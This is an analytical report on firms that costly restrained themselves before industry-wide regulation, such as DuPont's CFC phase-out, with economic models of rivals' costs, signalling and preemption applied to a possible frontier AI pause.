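# Costly corporate self-restraint that prompted industry-wide regulation, and its bearing on a frontier AI pause

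## What the pattern is and which cases show it

Costly self-restraint is a firm's decision to stop or limit something profitable, at real expense to itself, when no law requires it. Sometimes the firm takes the loss while its competitors carry on. In a few well-known cases, a rule followed that held those competitors to something similar. In March 1988 DuPont, then the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), pledged to stop making them. CFCs were used in refrigeration, foams, aerosols and cleaning, and they destroy stratospheric ozone. In June 1990 the parties to an international treaty agreed to phase them out completely. Four other American cases follow roughly the same pattern: Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol capsules after a series of poisonings, StarKist's refusal to buy tuna from boats that net dolphins, the settlements that the small cigarette maker Liggett reached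 on its own with state governments, and 3M's exit from PFOS, a long-lasting fluorinated chemical that accumulates in people and animals.

In 2026 people began applying this pattern to AI. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have delayed or halted parts of their own work on safety grounds, and some people hope that if one company makes a sacrifice, limits on all of them will follow.

In this report, the first mover is the firm that restrains itself before its competitors do. An industry-wide rule is a treaty, statute, agency regulation or binding settlement that also constrains those competitors. Parallel promises by companies do not count, even if nearly every company makes one. For example, in January 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked eight major companies to cut PFOA, a chemical related to PFOS, by 95 percent in their emissions and products by 2010, and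 to work toward eliminating it by 2015. EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme says that all eight had made commitments by 1 March and that all state they met the goals. It adds that companies outside the programme may still make, import and use PFOA.

### Compliance, publicity and lobbying

A firm that obeys a law also gives something up, but it has no choice, and its competitors must obey the same law. A firm that acts because it expects a rule still shows self-restraint, but only to the extent that it does more than current law requires, which economists call overcompliance. When DuPont made its pledge, the United States had already signed the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which committed it to reducing certain CFCs to 50 percent of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). DuPont promised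 to go to zero, so its restraint lay mostly in giving up the remaining half, which the treaty did not require.

On the day of the announcement, a public relations gesture that gives up little can look much like real self-restraint. DuPont's pledge came in letters from its chairman to several senators, and as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, he did not say when production would cease. A wish for good publicity does not disqualify a decision, though. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's regulatory strategy, found that the company's vice-president for external affairs wanted it to announce first and collect the largest share of the public credit. The useful test is whether the firm gave up something an outsider can identify, such as a product line or months of lead over a rival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace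 the Frontier?*, raised a related doubt about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after its chief executive called for slower AI progress. Karpf wrote that even if the concern was genuine, the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A firm that lobbies without sacrifice leaves its own business unchanged until the rule arrives. DuPont also did this before it pledged to phase out CFCs. In September 1986 it supported international limits on CFC output, but for another eighteen months it kept selling CFCs and maintained that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. After the pledge, it combined sacrifice with lobbying. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, restated the company's commitment to a total phase-out and urged all nations to ratify the Montreal Protocol faster and consider further steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026),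 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. A firm can ask for a rule and still fit the pattern, provided it makes some sacrifice of its own before the rule arrives.

### The five cases and their legal forms

The table lists the cases in the order the firms acted. Each date of restraint is the date of the public announcement or agreement; firms sometimes took years to carry out the decision.

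| First mover and restraint | Date of restraint | Rule that followed | Date of rule | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson: nationwide recall of Tylenol capsules | October 1982 | Food and Drug Administration requirement of tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines | November 1982 | Agency regulation |
| DuPont: pledge to end CFC production | March 1988 | London amendments to the Montreal Protocol, with a total phase-out by 2000 | June 1990 | Treaty amendment |
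| StarKist: pledge to sell only dolphin-safe tuna | April 1990 | Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act | November 1990 | Labelling statute |
| Liggett: separate settlements with states | March 1996 and March 1997 | Master Settlement Agreement between states and cigarette makers | November 1998 | Settlement contract |
| 3M: phase-out of PFOS | May 2000 | EPA notice requirement for new uses of PFOS and related chemicals | March and December 2002 | Rule on new uses |

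The DuPont row needs the most care. The company pledged to give up CFCs six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol and a little over two years before they amended it in London to require a total phase-out. DuPont's sacrifice therefore came before the total phase-out, but it did not produce the Protocol itself.

Liggett fits the definition of self-restraint most loosely. It kept selling cigarettes but gave up money and the industry's common legal defence.

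The legal forms also differ in how firmly they bind competitors. A packaging regulation applies directly to every maker of the product. A treaty amendment binds companies only after governments turn it into domestic law, as Congress did for the CFC phase-out in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990. NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency that enforces the tuna statute, describes it in *Dolphin-Safe Tuna* as setting the conditions under which tuna may carry a dolphin-safe label, so the statute's conditions apply only to companies that want to use the label. 3M's competitors came under a significant new use rule, which requires a company to notify EPA before starting a listed use of a chemical. That is less than a ban, and EPA still records some limited ongoing uses of PFOS. The Master Settlement Agreement is a contract and binds the companies that signed it.

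The rules sometimes differed from the voluntary restraint that preceded them. Johnson & Johnson took capsules off the shelves, but the regulation covered how manufacturers seal their packages. StarKist changed which tuna it bought, and Congress then regulated what canners could print on their labels. Only the CFC amendments required every company to do what the first mover had promised, which was to stop making the product.

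The list is also biased because it includes only cases where a rule followed. It leaves out any costly self-restraint that was not followed by a matching industry-wide rule, so we can't tell from these five cases how many of those there were.

### Sequence, cause and net cost

The popular story that a company did the right thing at great expense and the law followed combines three claims: the restraint came before the rule, it caused the rule, and it left the firm worse off on balance. Any one of these can be true without the others.

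Dates show whether a company acted before a rule, once it is clear which rule is at issue. Companies played different roles in an earlier round of CFC regulation. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a consumer-products company, announced that it would drop CFCs from its aerosol sprays, and other large companies followed. Federal agencies banned CFC propellants in spray cans in March 1978. Johnson Wax was a first mover for that rule, while DuPont was arguing that the science did not yet warrant restrictions.

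To say that a firm's restraint caused a rule is to say that without the restraint the rule would have come later, in a weaker form, or not at all. The order of events cannot settle this. Restraint may bring a rule closer by showing that the industry can live with it, but firms may also restrain themselves because they expect a rule, or an outside event, such as a set of deaths or a scientific finding, may drive both. These explanations are hard to separate in the case of DuPont's pledge, which came about a week after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials recognised that the findings would soon speed up the regulatory timetable, which makes the pledge partly a response to an expected rule. Maxwell and Briscoe also judge that the industry's position, together with the mounting scientific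 case, was critical to the London amendments. Lee Thomas, then head of EPA, said the pledge signalled that substitutes could be available in the near future. An executive at ICI, a British rival, was unimpressed and said it had long been clear that CFCs of this kind would ultimately disappear. These judgements are compatible if the pledge affected when the phase-out happened more than whether it happened.

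A restraint counts as costly here if the firm gives up sales, even if it gains on balance by selling a replacement or because its competitors bear a heavier burden. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont expected to gain from giving up CFCs. Its two main CFCs had not been highly profitable since the late 1970s, and substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while CFCs remained on sale, so the new market depended on governments removing them. A DuPont manager, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody discussed the decision's financial effect in the week it was made. That may well be true, but it would not rebut Maxwell and Briscoe's argument, since on their account the company had already made its commercial turn toward substitutes in 1986. DuPont did not receive all the gain it expected, because Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs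 and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's replacement.

How much DuPont gave up also depends on what would have happened otherwise. It gave up a large business if CFCs would have stayed legal, but only a few years of poor margins if governments were about to ban them anyway. The more certain the rule already was, the less the firm sacrificed by moving early, and the less its move can have contributed to the rule. If the restraint did bring about the rule, and the rule then opened a profitable market, the early loss starts to look like an investment. The popular story holds only if the restraint made a real difference to the rule and the firm still ended up worse off.

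The same difficulty has already appeared with AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news that included a delay to its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the company's chief executive had proposed industry-wide legislation at the same time, but it is a reason not to assume that a delay must hurt the firm that announces it.

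### What a frontier AI pause has to do with this

A frontier AI pause is a developer's decision to halt or delay the training, testing or release of its most capable models for safety reasons. A company may pause alone or by arrangement with others. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed an arrangement in which a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain work, and other developers, once notified, stop related work too. The corporate cases bear on pausing alone, because they seem to show how one company's sacrifice could lead to limits on all. A LessWrong post, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, argues that if Anthropic stopped developing capabilities for three months and put its resources into safety, rivals would come under enormous pressure to follow, and politicians would see that regulation was urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,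 Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026). He also announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He wants binding law as well, because a single company that did not comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's summary in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that a pause without stated conditions for ending it is merely a deferral. Several commenters on the LessWrong post doubted that a pause would have the political effect it described, and one called a unilateral pause a one-time, irreversible move with very little chance of cascading into a global one.

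## Why a firm that has restrained itself may want a rule for everyone

A firm that gives up a profitable practice on its own bears the cost of the change and loses some customers to competitors who carry on as before. A rule that also binds those competitors reduces the loss of customers. If the rule burdens them much more than it burdens the first firm, it can also make up for the cost of the change. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs".

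### Raising rivals' costs

The idea comes from competition law. Lawyers had concentrated on predatory pricing, in which a large firm accepts losses on low prices until its competitors give up. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm can often do better by making its competitors' business more expensive. This can be profitable even if the competitors stay in the market. A competitor with higher costs quickly cuts its output, so the firm can raise its price or market share straight away, without needing large reserves to survive a price war. Salop and Scheffman's examples include persuading suppliers to refuse a competitor, advertising so heavily that less efficient firms must spend even more to keep up, and mandatory product standards, which may shut competitors out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

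Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small competitors, which take that price as given. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less, and some of their customers turn to the dominant firm. The dominant firm profits if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost does. If customers will buy the same amount at any price, the price can rise by the full increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). The dominant firm gains nothing if customers would all stop buying at the slightest increase.

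A smaller example with two firms shows what this means for a first mover. The firms sell the same product, and each chooses its output given what the other produces. The price is 100 minus their total output. If q1 and q2 are the outputs of the first mover and its rival, and c1 and c2 their costs per unit, the first mover's profit is (100 − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1. This is largest when 100 − 2q1 − q2 − c1 = 0. The rival's best output satisfies the same equation with the two firms swapped, and solving the pair gives:

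q1 = (100 − 2c1 + c2) / 3

At the first mover's best output, the price minus the firm's unit cost equals that output, q1, so its profit is q1 squared. In the table, both firms start with a unit cost of 20, and the first mover then adopts a safer method with a unit cost of 30.

| Situation | First mover's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Price | First mover's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
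| Neither firm restrains itself | 20 | 20 | 46.7 | 711 | 711 |
| First mover restrains itself alone | 30 | 20 | 50.0 | 400 | 900 |
| Rule with equal costs | 30 | 30 | 53.3 | 544 | 544 |
| Rule that costs the rival more | 30 | 40 | 56.7 | 711 | 278 |
| Rule that costs the rival much more | 30 | 50 | 60.0 | 900 | 100 |

By acting alone, the first mover loses 311 and its rival gains 189. A rule that merely puts the rival in the same position restores 144 of the first mover's loss. In the formula, every unit added to the rival's cost adds a third of a unit to the first mover's output, so once the first mover is committed to the safer method, it gains from any rule that raises the rival's cost. Its commercial interest in a rule is the same whether it restrained itself purely from conscience or planned the whole thing for profit.

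It is much harder for the first mover to end up better off than it was at the start. The formula gives its own cost twice the weight of the rival's, so it gains only if the rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as the first mover's. Under the equal rule, the price rises by 6.7, which does not cover the first mover's extra cost of 10. When the rival's cost reaches 40, the price has risen by exactly 10 and the first mover breaks even.

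An equal rule appeals only to a first mover that can't or won't go back to the old method, perhaps because it has closed a plant, made a public promise or become convinced that the product is dangerous. A first mover that can go back returns to 711, which is better than 544. A firm that restrained itself only to make money needs a rule that costs its rival more than twice as much.

Whether the first mover gains also depends on the kind of cost. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional theory has focused on variable costs, which rise with each unit produced. In this example, a fixed cost, such as an annual inspection fee, would leave both firms' output and the price unchanged, so both would earn less. The first mover could gain from such a rule only if the fee drove its rival out or kept a new competitor away.

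### Who wins if firms bid for rules

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) applied this reasoning to government in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*. They argued that a firm gains under the same conditions whether it raises its competitors' costs privately or persuades a regulator to do it. The market price depends on the cost of the marginal units, the most expensive output the market still needs. A firm therefore profits from a rule that raises the cost of those units by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

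They also considered an extreme political system in which the firms that want a rule must outbid the firms that would lose from it. The first mover in the two-firm example would lose every such auction. Compared with restraining itself alone, it gains 144 from the equal rule, but its rival loses 356. Even under the harshest rule in the table, the first mover gains 500 and the rival loses 800. The first mover therefore needs support from people who want the rule for reasons other than profit.

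### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the best-known account of where that support comes from. Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. To his surprise, companies did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of them. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

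In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle made the stronger claim that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The moral campaigners give politicians a reason they can defend in public, and the firms that expect to profit help pay for the politics. He thought that neither moral argument nor campaign money was enough on its own. After a rule passes, the campaigners also help the firms by watching whether everyone obeys it.

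The two groups want different details in the law. Bootleggers would back a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, which would lose them customers. Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to have scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning exhaust gases, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States. Power companies could no longer avoid the cost of scrubbers by buying low-sulfur coal from the eastern producers' competitors in the West.

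A first mover may care about details such as whether the rule requires the firm's own method, when it takes effect and which existing plants are exempt. Yandle notes that a company with a patent on one technology is unlikely to support a standard that lets competitors reach the same result by a cheaper method. Campaigners may care very little about such details, provided the harm stops.

The costs of a rule can fall so unevenly that a firm bears a real cost and still comes out well ahead. In the early 1990s, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Yandle cites, rules protecting the northern spotted owl restricted logging by the timber company Weyerhaeuser on 320,000 acres. The rules also closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to logging, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year earlier.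 The company was obeying the law, so this is not a case of self-restraint.

Unlike a bootlegger, a first mover acts in public and gives something up. It may also make the moral argument itself. Yandle saw companies and officials begin to do this after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, when, as he put it, bootleggers showed up in Baptist costumes. In June 1998 Shell left an industry group that opposed the agreement. Friends of the Earth took credit for the departure, while Shell's chairman spoke of promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves. Gas stood to take business from coal if carbon became expensive. Shell may also have been sincere, and its commercial interest does not settle whether it was.

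The theory fits almost any rule. Most rules benefit some company, and most have a moral argument behind them, so finding both groups does not show that their alliance produced the rule. Salop and colleagues were more cautious. They found little decisive evidence that profit was the only explanation for environmental or safety laws, and noted that a rule can help consumers and enrich some producers at the same time. They also offered a test that can rule out the profit motive. If a regulation could not plausibly raise the price by more than it raised a firm's own costs, then the firm did not seek it for that profit. If it could, the profit motive is possible but unproven.

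The moral arguments that succeed also vary dramatically from one US administration to the next, according to *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's later review of the theory that draws on experience in several administrations. A first mover's sacrifice could therefore win it allies under one government but not under another.

### What a regulator can learn from a firm's restraint

None of this explains why a firm would restrain itself first. Yandle's bootleggers give up nothing, and Salop and Scheffman say one advantage of raising rivals' costs is that the firm doesn't have to sacrifice profits in the short run. A firm that only wanted the rule could lobby for it and keep its profits in the meantime.

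Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, argues that a regulator has good reason to believe a firm's costly action when it would not believe a lobbyist. His model has two firms, a regulator and two periods. A clean method removes some harm but costs more than the dirty one. Both firms know whether the clean method is cheap or expensive, but the regulator does not. The regulator does know that one firm, the first mover, can use the method at a lower cost than its rival, perhaps because that firm developed the technology. The regulator wants the best outcome for society, counting consumers, profits and the harm, and would require the clean method only if the method were cheap. At the start, it thinks a low cost is too unlikely to justify a rule.

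In the first period, the first mover chooses whether to adopt the clean method voluntarily. The regulator observes this choice, revises its opinion and decides whether to require the method in the second period. The rival keeps using the dirty method as long as it is allowed to. It can complain that the clean method is ruinously expensive, but it would say the same if the method were cheap, so the regulator learns nothing from the complaint.

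The first mover's claims about the method's cost are no more useful. Denicolò assumes that the firm would profit from the rule whether the method is cheap or expensive, so it would call the method cheap either way. When the firms compete by choosing output, this assumption requires the rule to raise the rival's cost by more than twice as much as the first mover's, the same condition as in the two-firm example. Adopting the method is more informative than talking about it, because adoption reduces the firm's profit more when the method is expensive.

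An extension of the two-firm example shows this. Suppose the clean method costs the first mover 25 per unit if it is cheap and 30 if it is expensive, and costs the rival 20 more in either case. The dirty method still costs each firm 20. The next table shows gains and losses relative to the first mover's profit of 711 when both firms use the dirty method.

| | Clean method is cheap | Clean method is expensive |
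|---|---|---|
| First mover's loss from one period of acting alone | 167 | 311 |
| First mover's gain from each period of the rule | 292 | 189 |
| Net result if the rule lasts one period | gain of 125 | loss of 122 |
| Net result if the rule lasts two periods | gain of 417 | gain of 67 |

If the rule will last as long as the restraint did, restraint is profitable only for a firm with a cheap method. A firm with an expensive one would lose money even if its restraint persuaded the regulator. A regulator that sees a firm adopt the method can therefore conclude that the method is cheap and make it compulsory. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of firm behave differently, which lets an observer tell them apart.

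If the rule will last twice as long as the restraint, a firm with an expensive method profits by bluffing. It loses 311 in the first period, then earns that back plus another 67 under the rule. Bluffing becomes profitable once the rule counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the period of restraint, which is also the threshold in one of Denicolò's numerical examples. If the rule counts for less than about 0.57 times as much, even a firm with a cheap method will not restrain itself. A short sacrifice before a long-lasting rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule would be cheap to obey.

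A regulator that knows firms may bluff cannot respond to every act of restraint with a rule, because then every firm would restrain itself and the regulator would learn nothing. Denicolò shows that firms with an expensive clean method may instead bluff only some of the time, and the regulator may respond to restraint with a rule only some of the time. Suppose each unit made by the dirty method does harm worth 17. A rule then benefits society by 140 per period if the clean method is cheap and harms it by 138 if the method is expensive, so the regulator wants the chance that the method is cheap to be at least about one half. If the regulator initially puts that chance at one in four, a firm with an expensive method will bluff about one time in three, and about half of the restraint that the regulator sees will be genuine. With a two-period rule, the regulator responds to restraint by regulating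 about 82 percent of the time, and some of those rules do more harm than good. In another equilibrium, the regulator ignores restraint and no firm attempts it, though Denicolò considers that one less reasonable.

Denicolò's clearest real example is gasoline in California. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner fuel called EC-X and asked the state's air regulator to consider it as a basis for its 1996 standards. Arco supported the new rules, but the industry association expected them to be expensive and strongly opposed them. A study by Brown, which Denicolò cites, found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. This suggests that Arco may have gained from its competitors' higher costs, although it doesn't show how much the regulator learned from EC-X.

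Lyon (2003), in *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts*, gives a similar account of voluntary action, and both he and Denicolò apply it to DuPont, which had a lead in substitutes for CFCs. Lyon also describes Alcoa, an aluminium producer that had cut its greenhouse gas emissions 22.5 percent below a 1990 benchmark and then decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. An Alcoa executive said it was particularly important that the law count past reductions when allocating emissions permits. Companies like these welcome a rule, whereas a firm that restrains itself to prevent regulation would prefer to have none.

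### Where the argument can fail

The regulator's inference depends on a link between the two firms' costs. In Denicolò's model, the rival always pays a fixed amount more than the first mover, and the regulator knows that amount. In practice, a company may find a product easy to give up because it sells very little of it or owns a patent that nobody else can use. Its restraint then shows that the change is cheap for that company, but is weak evidence of the cost to its competitors. A regulator that misses this will underestimate the cost of the rule.

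A company may also stop even though stopping is very expensive, because it fears lawsuits or its managers think the product is wrong. A regulator that took this as evidence that compliance is cheap would be mistaken, even though the company was not bluffing. The company's reasons are therefore worth investigating even if its sacrifice is plainly real.

The regulator in Denicolò's model is also unusually fair-minded. Lyon warns that a regulator concerned mainly with a domestic company's interests might use what it learns to impose standards that weaken competition and raise prices while bringing few environmental benefits. Better information leads to better rules only if the regulator gives proper weight to everyone the rules affect.

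The argument also depends on whether the rule applies to new competitors. In a second version of his model, Denicolò considers a single established firm and a newcomer that must pay a fixed cost to enter. Here a rule can raise the established firm's profit even if it raises both firms' costs equally. With the numbers used above, the newcomer would earn 711 before the entry cost without the rule and 544 with it, so if entry costs 600, the rule keeps it out. The established firm then has the market to itself and earns 1,225, despite its higher unit cost of 30. Similarly, Yandle points out that federal environmental standards generally set stricter limits for new and expanding plants than for existing ones, which protects the companies already in business.

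Some evidence suggests that environmental rules favour large producers. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, an article in the magazine Regulation, found that such rules reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. This fits the theory, but large producers could have benefited from the rules without asking for them.

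A newcomer outside the regulator's reach has the opposite effect. Suppose the equal rule is in force, the first mover and its rival both have unit costs of 30, and a foreign producer with a unit cost of 20 enters the market. The foreign producer earns 625 before any cost of entry, and the two regulated firms earn 225 each. The first mover is now worse off than when it restrained itself alone and earned 400. The rule may even attract the foreign firm by raising prices. Without the rule, the foreign firm would have earned 506 before the cost of entry, so if entry costs 550, it enters only after the government regulates.

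A harsher rule does not help the first mover. If it raises the domestic rival's cost to 50, the rival stops producing, but the foreign firm takes its place. The first mover earns 400 again, and the foreign firm earns 900, the same as the rival earned before there was any rule. If many foreign producers could enter, the price would hardly rise, and the first mover would be in the position Salop and Scheffman describe, where customers leave as soon as the price goes up.

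The harm may also move abroad. Yandle made this objection to the Kyoto agreement. Using forecasts he called crude, he argued that rising emissions in developing countries would largely offset the cuts promised by industrialised ones. A firm that restrains itself first and faces foreign competition therefore has a reason to ask for an international agreement, or for a rule that covers everything sold in its home market, including imports.

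## How self-restraint can keep rules away or weaken them

A firm may also restrain itself in the hope of forestalling a rule, which economists call preemption. If it removes enough of a harm, the people demanding a law may decide that the rest is not worth a political fight. In March 1995 six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives, and the Wall Street Journal described the agreement as an effort to head off legal restrictions. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) cites this agreement as an example and models when such efforts succeed.

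### When citizens stay out of politics

The model has three stages. First, firms choose how far to restrain themselves, if at all. Second, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, which determines the rule. Third, the firms compete under the resulting limits. The firms are identical, so none can gain by raising rivals' costs, and all want weak rules.

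Organising takes citizens a lot of time and money. They have to find out how the pollution affects them and which remedies would work, then agree on a strategy. Firms are fewer and know their own costs, so the model assumes that they can organise without spending any time or money.

Let B(R) be the value to citizens of the rule they expect to win, B(V) the value of what the firms do voluntarily, and F the cost of organising and lobbying. Citizens act only if their gain from the rule over the voluntary level exceeds that cost:

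B(R) − B(V) > F

Suppose the rule is worth 10 to citizens and organising costs them 4. Firms can then forestall the rule with voluntary steps worth 6, because winning it would gain citizens only another 4, which is no more than organising costs them. If organising costs 1, the firms must offer steps worth 9. If organising costs 10 or more, citizens will not organise even if the industry does nothing, so the firms have no political reason to restrain themselves.

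Forestalling a rule can also require firms to cooperate. Each firm pays for its own restraint, but all of them benefit if no rule is passed, so each would prefer that the others act. Maxwell and colleagues show that a firm will still do its share if its contribution determines whether citizens organise. But in some cases uncoordinated firms fail to forestall a rule when an industry acting jointly would succeed. They therefore favour letting firms agree on pollution cuts without fear of antitrust prosecution.

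### When the rule might not pass

Citizens who organise may still lose. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, add this possibility in a simpler model, where citizens value each unit of restraint equally. If M is the level a rule would require, k the cost of organising and ρ the probability that the rule passes, the voluntary level that forestalls it is:

V = M − k/ρ

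With the first example's numbers, M is 10 and k is 4. If the rule is certain to pass, the voluntary restraint required is again 6, but if its chance of passing is 80 percent, 5 is enough.

Firms may restrain themselves less as a rule becomes more likely. The next table assumes an organising cost of 1 and a cost to the industry of z²/20 for a level of restraint z. The industry compares the cost of forestalling the rule with the expected cost of doing nothing.

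| Chance that the rule passes | Restraint needed to forestall it | Cost of forestalling | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Do nothing, since citizens stay out |
| 15 percent | 3.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | Forestall |
| 50 percent | 8.0 | 3.20 | 2.50 | Take its chances |
| 90 percent | 8.9 | 3.95 | 4.50 | Forestall |

When the chance of a rule is 15 percent, a little voluntary action is enough to keep citizens from campaigning for it. At 90 percent, the industry will almost certainly have to comply anyway, so it does better to offer slightly less than the rule would require and avoid the fight. In between, preventing the rule through voluntary action is expensive, and the industry has a fair chance of avoiding regulation without it. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an industry may therefore act early in the life of an issue, stop, and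 act again when a law is close. An industry that does nothing may be facing a serious threat that it has decided to fight.

### Evidence from toxic releases and experiments

In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, many of them otherwise unregulated. The public saw the first figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues used these reports to test whether firms pollute less where the threat of regulation is greater. They studied 17 unregulated chemicals in the fifty states from 1987 to 1992, measuring releases per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries responsible for most of the releases. They used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a proxy for the threat, because a state with many members has people who care about pollution and an organisation ready to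 campaign.

Each additional member per thousand residents was associated with releases per dollar that were lower by about 5 percent of the national average. This effect is modest, since the average state had 2.2 members per thousand. Releases also fell every year for reasons that membership does not explain, by nearly twice the effect of one extra member per thousand.

Environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, which would produce the same pattern without any threat of regulation. To address this, Maxwell and colleagues first predicted each state's membership from factors such as education and voting, then used the predictions in place of the actual numbers. This solves the problem only if education and voting have no separate connection to pollution. It would fail if, for example, states with more graduates also had newer factories.

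Nobody has comparable figures from before 1987, so the study can't show how much of the decline came from making the data public. Pressure from investors may also have contributed. Konar and Cohen, whom Maxwell and colleagues cite, found that the firms whose shares fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

The 17 chemicals were also the targets of 33/50, a voluntary programme that EPA announced in 1991. It asked firms to cut their releases by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing or failing. Releases of these chemicals fell 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, against 22 percent for the other reported chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled that federal regulation was coming. Researchers disagree about whether it reduced pollution at all. According to Innes and Sam (2008),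 in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, an earlier study credited the programme with significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time.

Even if the threat of regulation did reduce toxic releases, that would not show that the reductions kept any rule away. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested more directly whether voluntary action can prevent regulation. It used experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, and a 2017 version of the study reported it only when nearly all companies did.

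An experiment of this kind measures people's views, which may influence regulation much less than an organised campaign or a new disaster does. Outside an experiment, a firm's announcement might instead increase support for regulation by drawing attention to a problem that people had not thought needed a law.

### Who gains when no rule arrives

Citizens who accept voluntary steps worth 6 to them are no worse off than if they had fought for rules worth 10, because the fight would have cost them 4, and the firms save money.

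Maxwell and colleagues go further and argue that citizens end up better off. In their model the firms cannot reverse their restraint, perhaps because they have built it into their factories. Citizens who fight anyway start from the level the firms have already reached, and the total ends up higher than if the firms had done nothing. Suppose each unit of voluntary restraint, V, reduces what the political contest would add by only 0.9 units, so that the total after a fight is 10 + 0.1V. If fighting costs citizens 4, the firms must offer V = 10 + 0.1V − 4, or about 6.7, to prevent a fight. Citizens would have had only 6 left after fighting an industry that did nothing.

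By the same calculation, citizens can end up slightly worse off when organising is very cheap. If it costs 1, the firms must offer 10, as much as the rule itself would give, but may still do so to save the expense of lobbying. If it costs 0.1, they would have to offer 11 and may prefer to fight. The citizens then win 10, pay 0.1 and have 9.9 left, less than the 10 they would have got if organising had cost 1. For this reason Maxwell and colleagues doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer groups that take part in regulation.

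These gains depend on one side's lobbying having little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. If the effect is large, voluntary restraint might weaken the citizens' threat to fight, and accepting it could leave them worse off. The restraint must also last. If a firm can go back to its old practice after the campaign has broken up, citizens may end up with neither the rule nor the restraint.

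The model also treats all citizens as identical and has them share the cost of organising equally. In practice, a few activists often pay for a campaign that protects many people. Someone who would have contributed nothing saves nothing when the firms offer 6.7 instead of 10, but still loses protection. A family living beside a factory could therefore be worse off even if forestalling regulation benefits citizens on average.

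An outcome can improve on the political contest without being good for society. In the model, the contest already produces too little protection because a large group of citizens has more trouble getting its members to contribute than a small group of firms does. Forestalling regulation may leave protection even further below the best level. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later theoretical study of boycotts, self-regulation and public rules, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

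### Influencing a rule that is coming anyway

A firm that cannot stop a rule may still be able to weaken it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, study two firms whose products differ in quality, which can include cleanliness. In their earlier *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, they found that a minimum standard leads both firms to improve their products and lower their prices, so society gains. If the better firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, however, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society loses. This is probably because a stricter standard can no longer improve that firm's product, so the regulator gains less from being strict.

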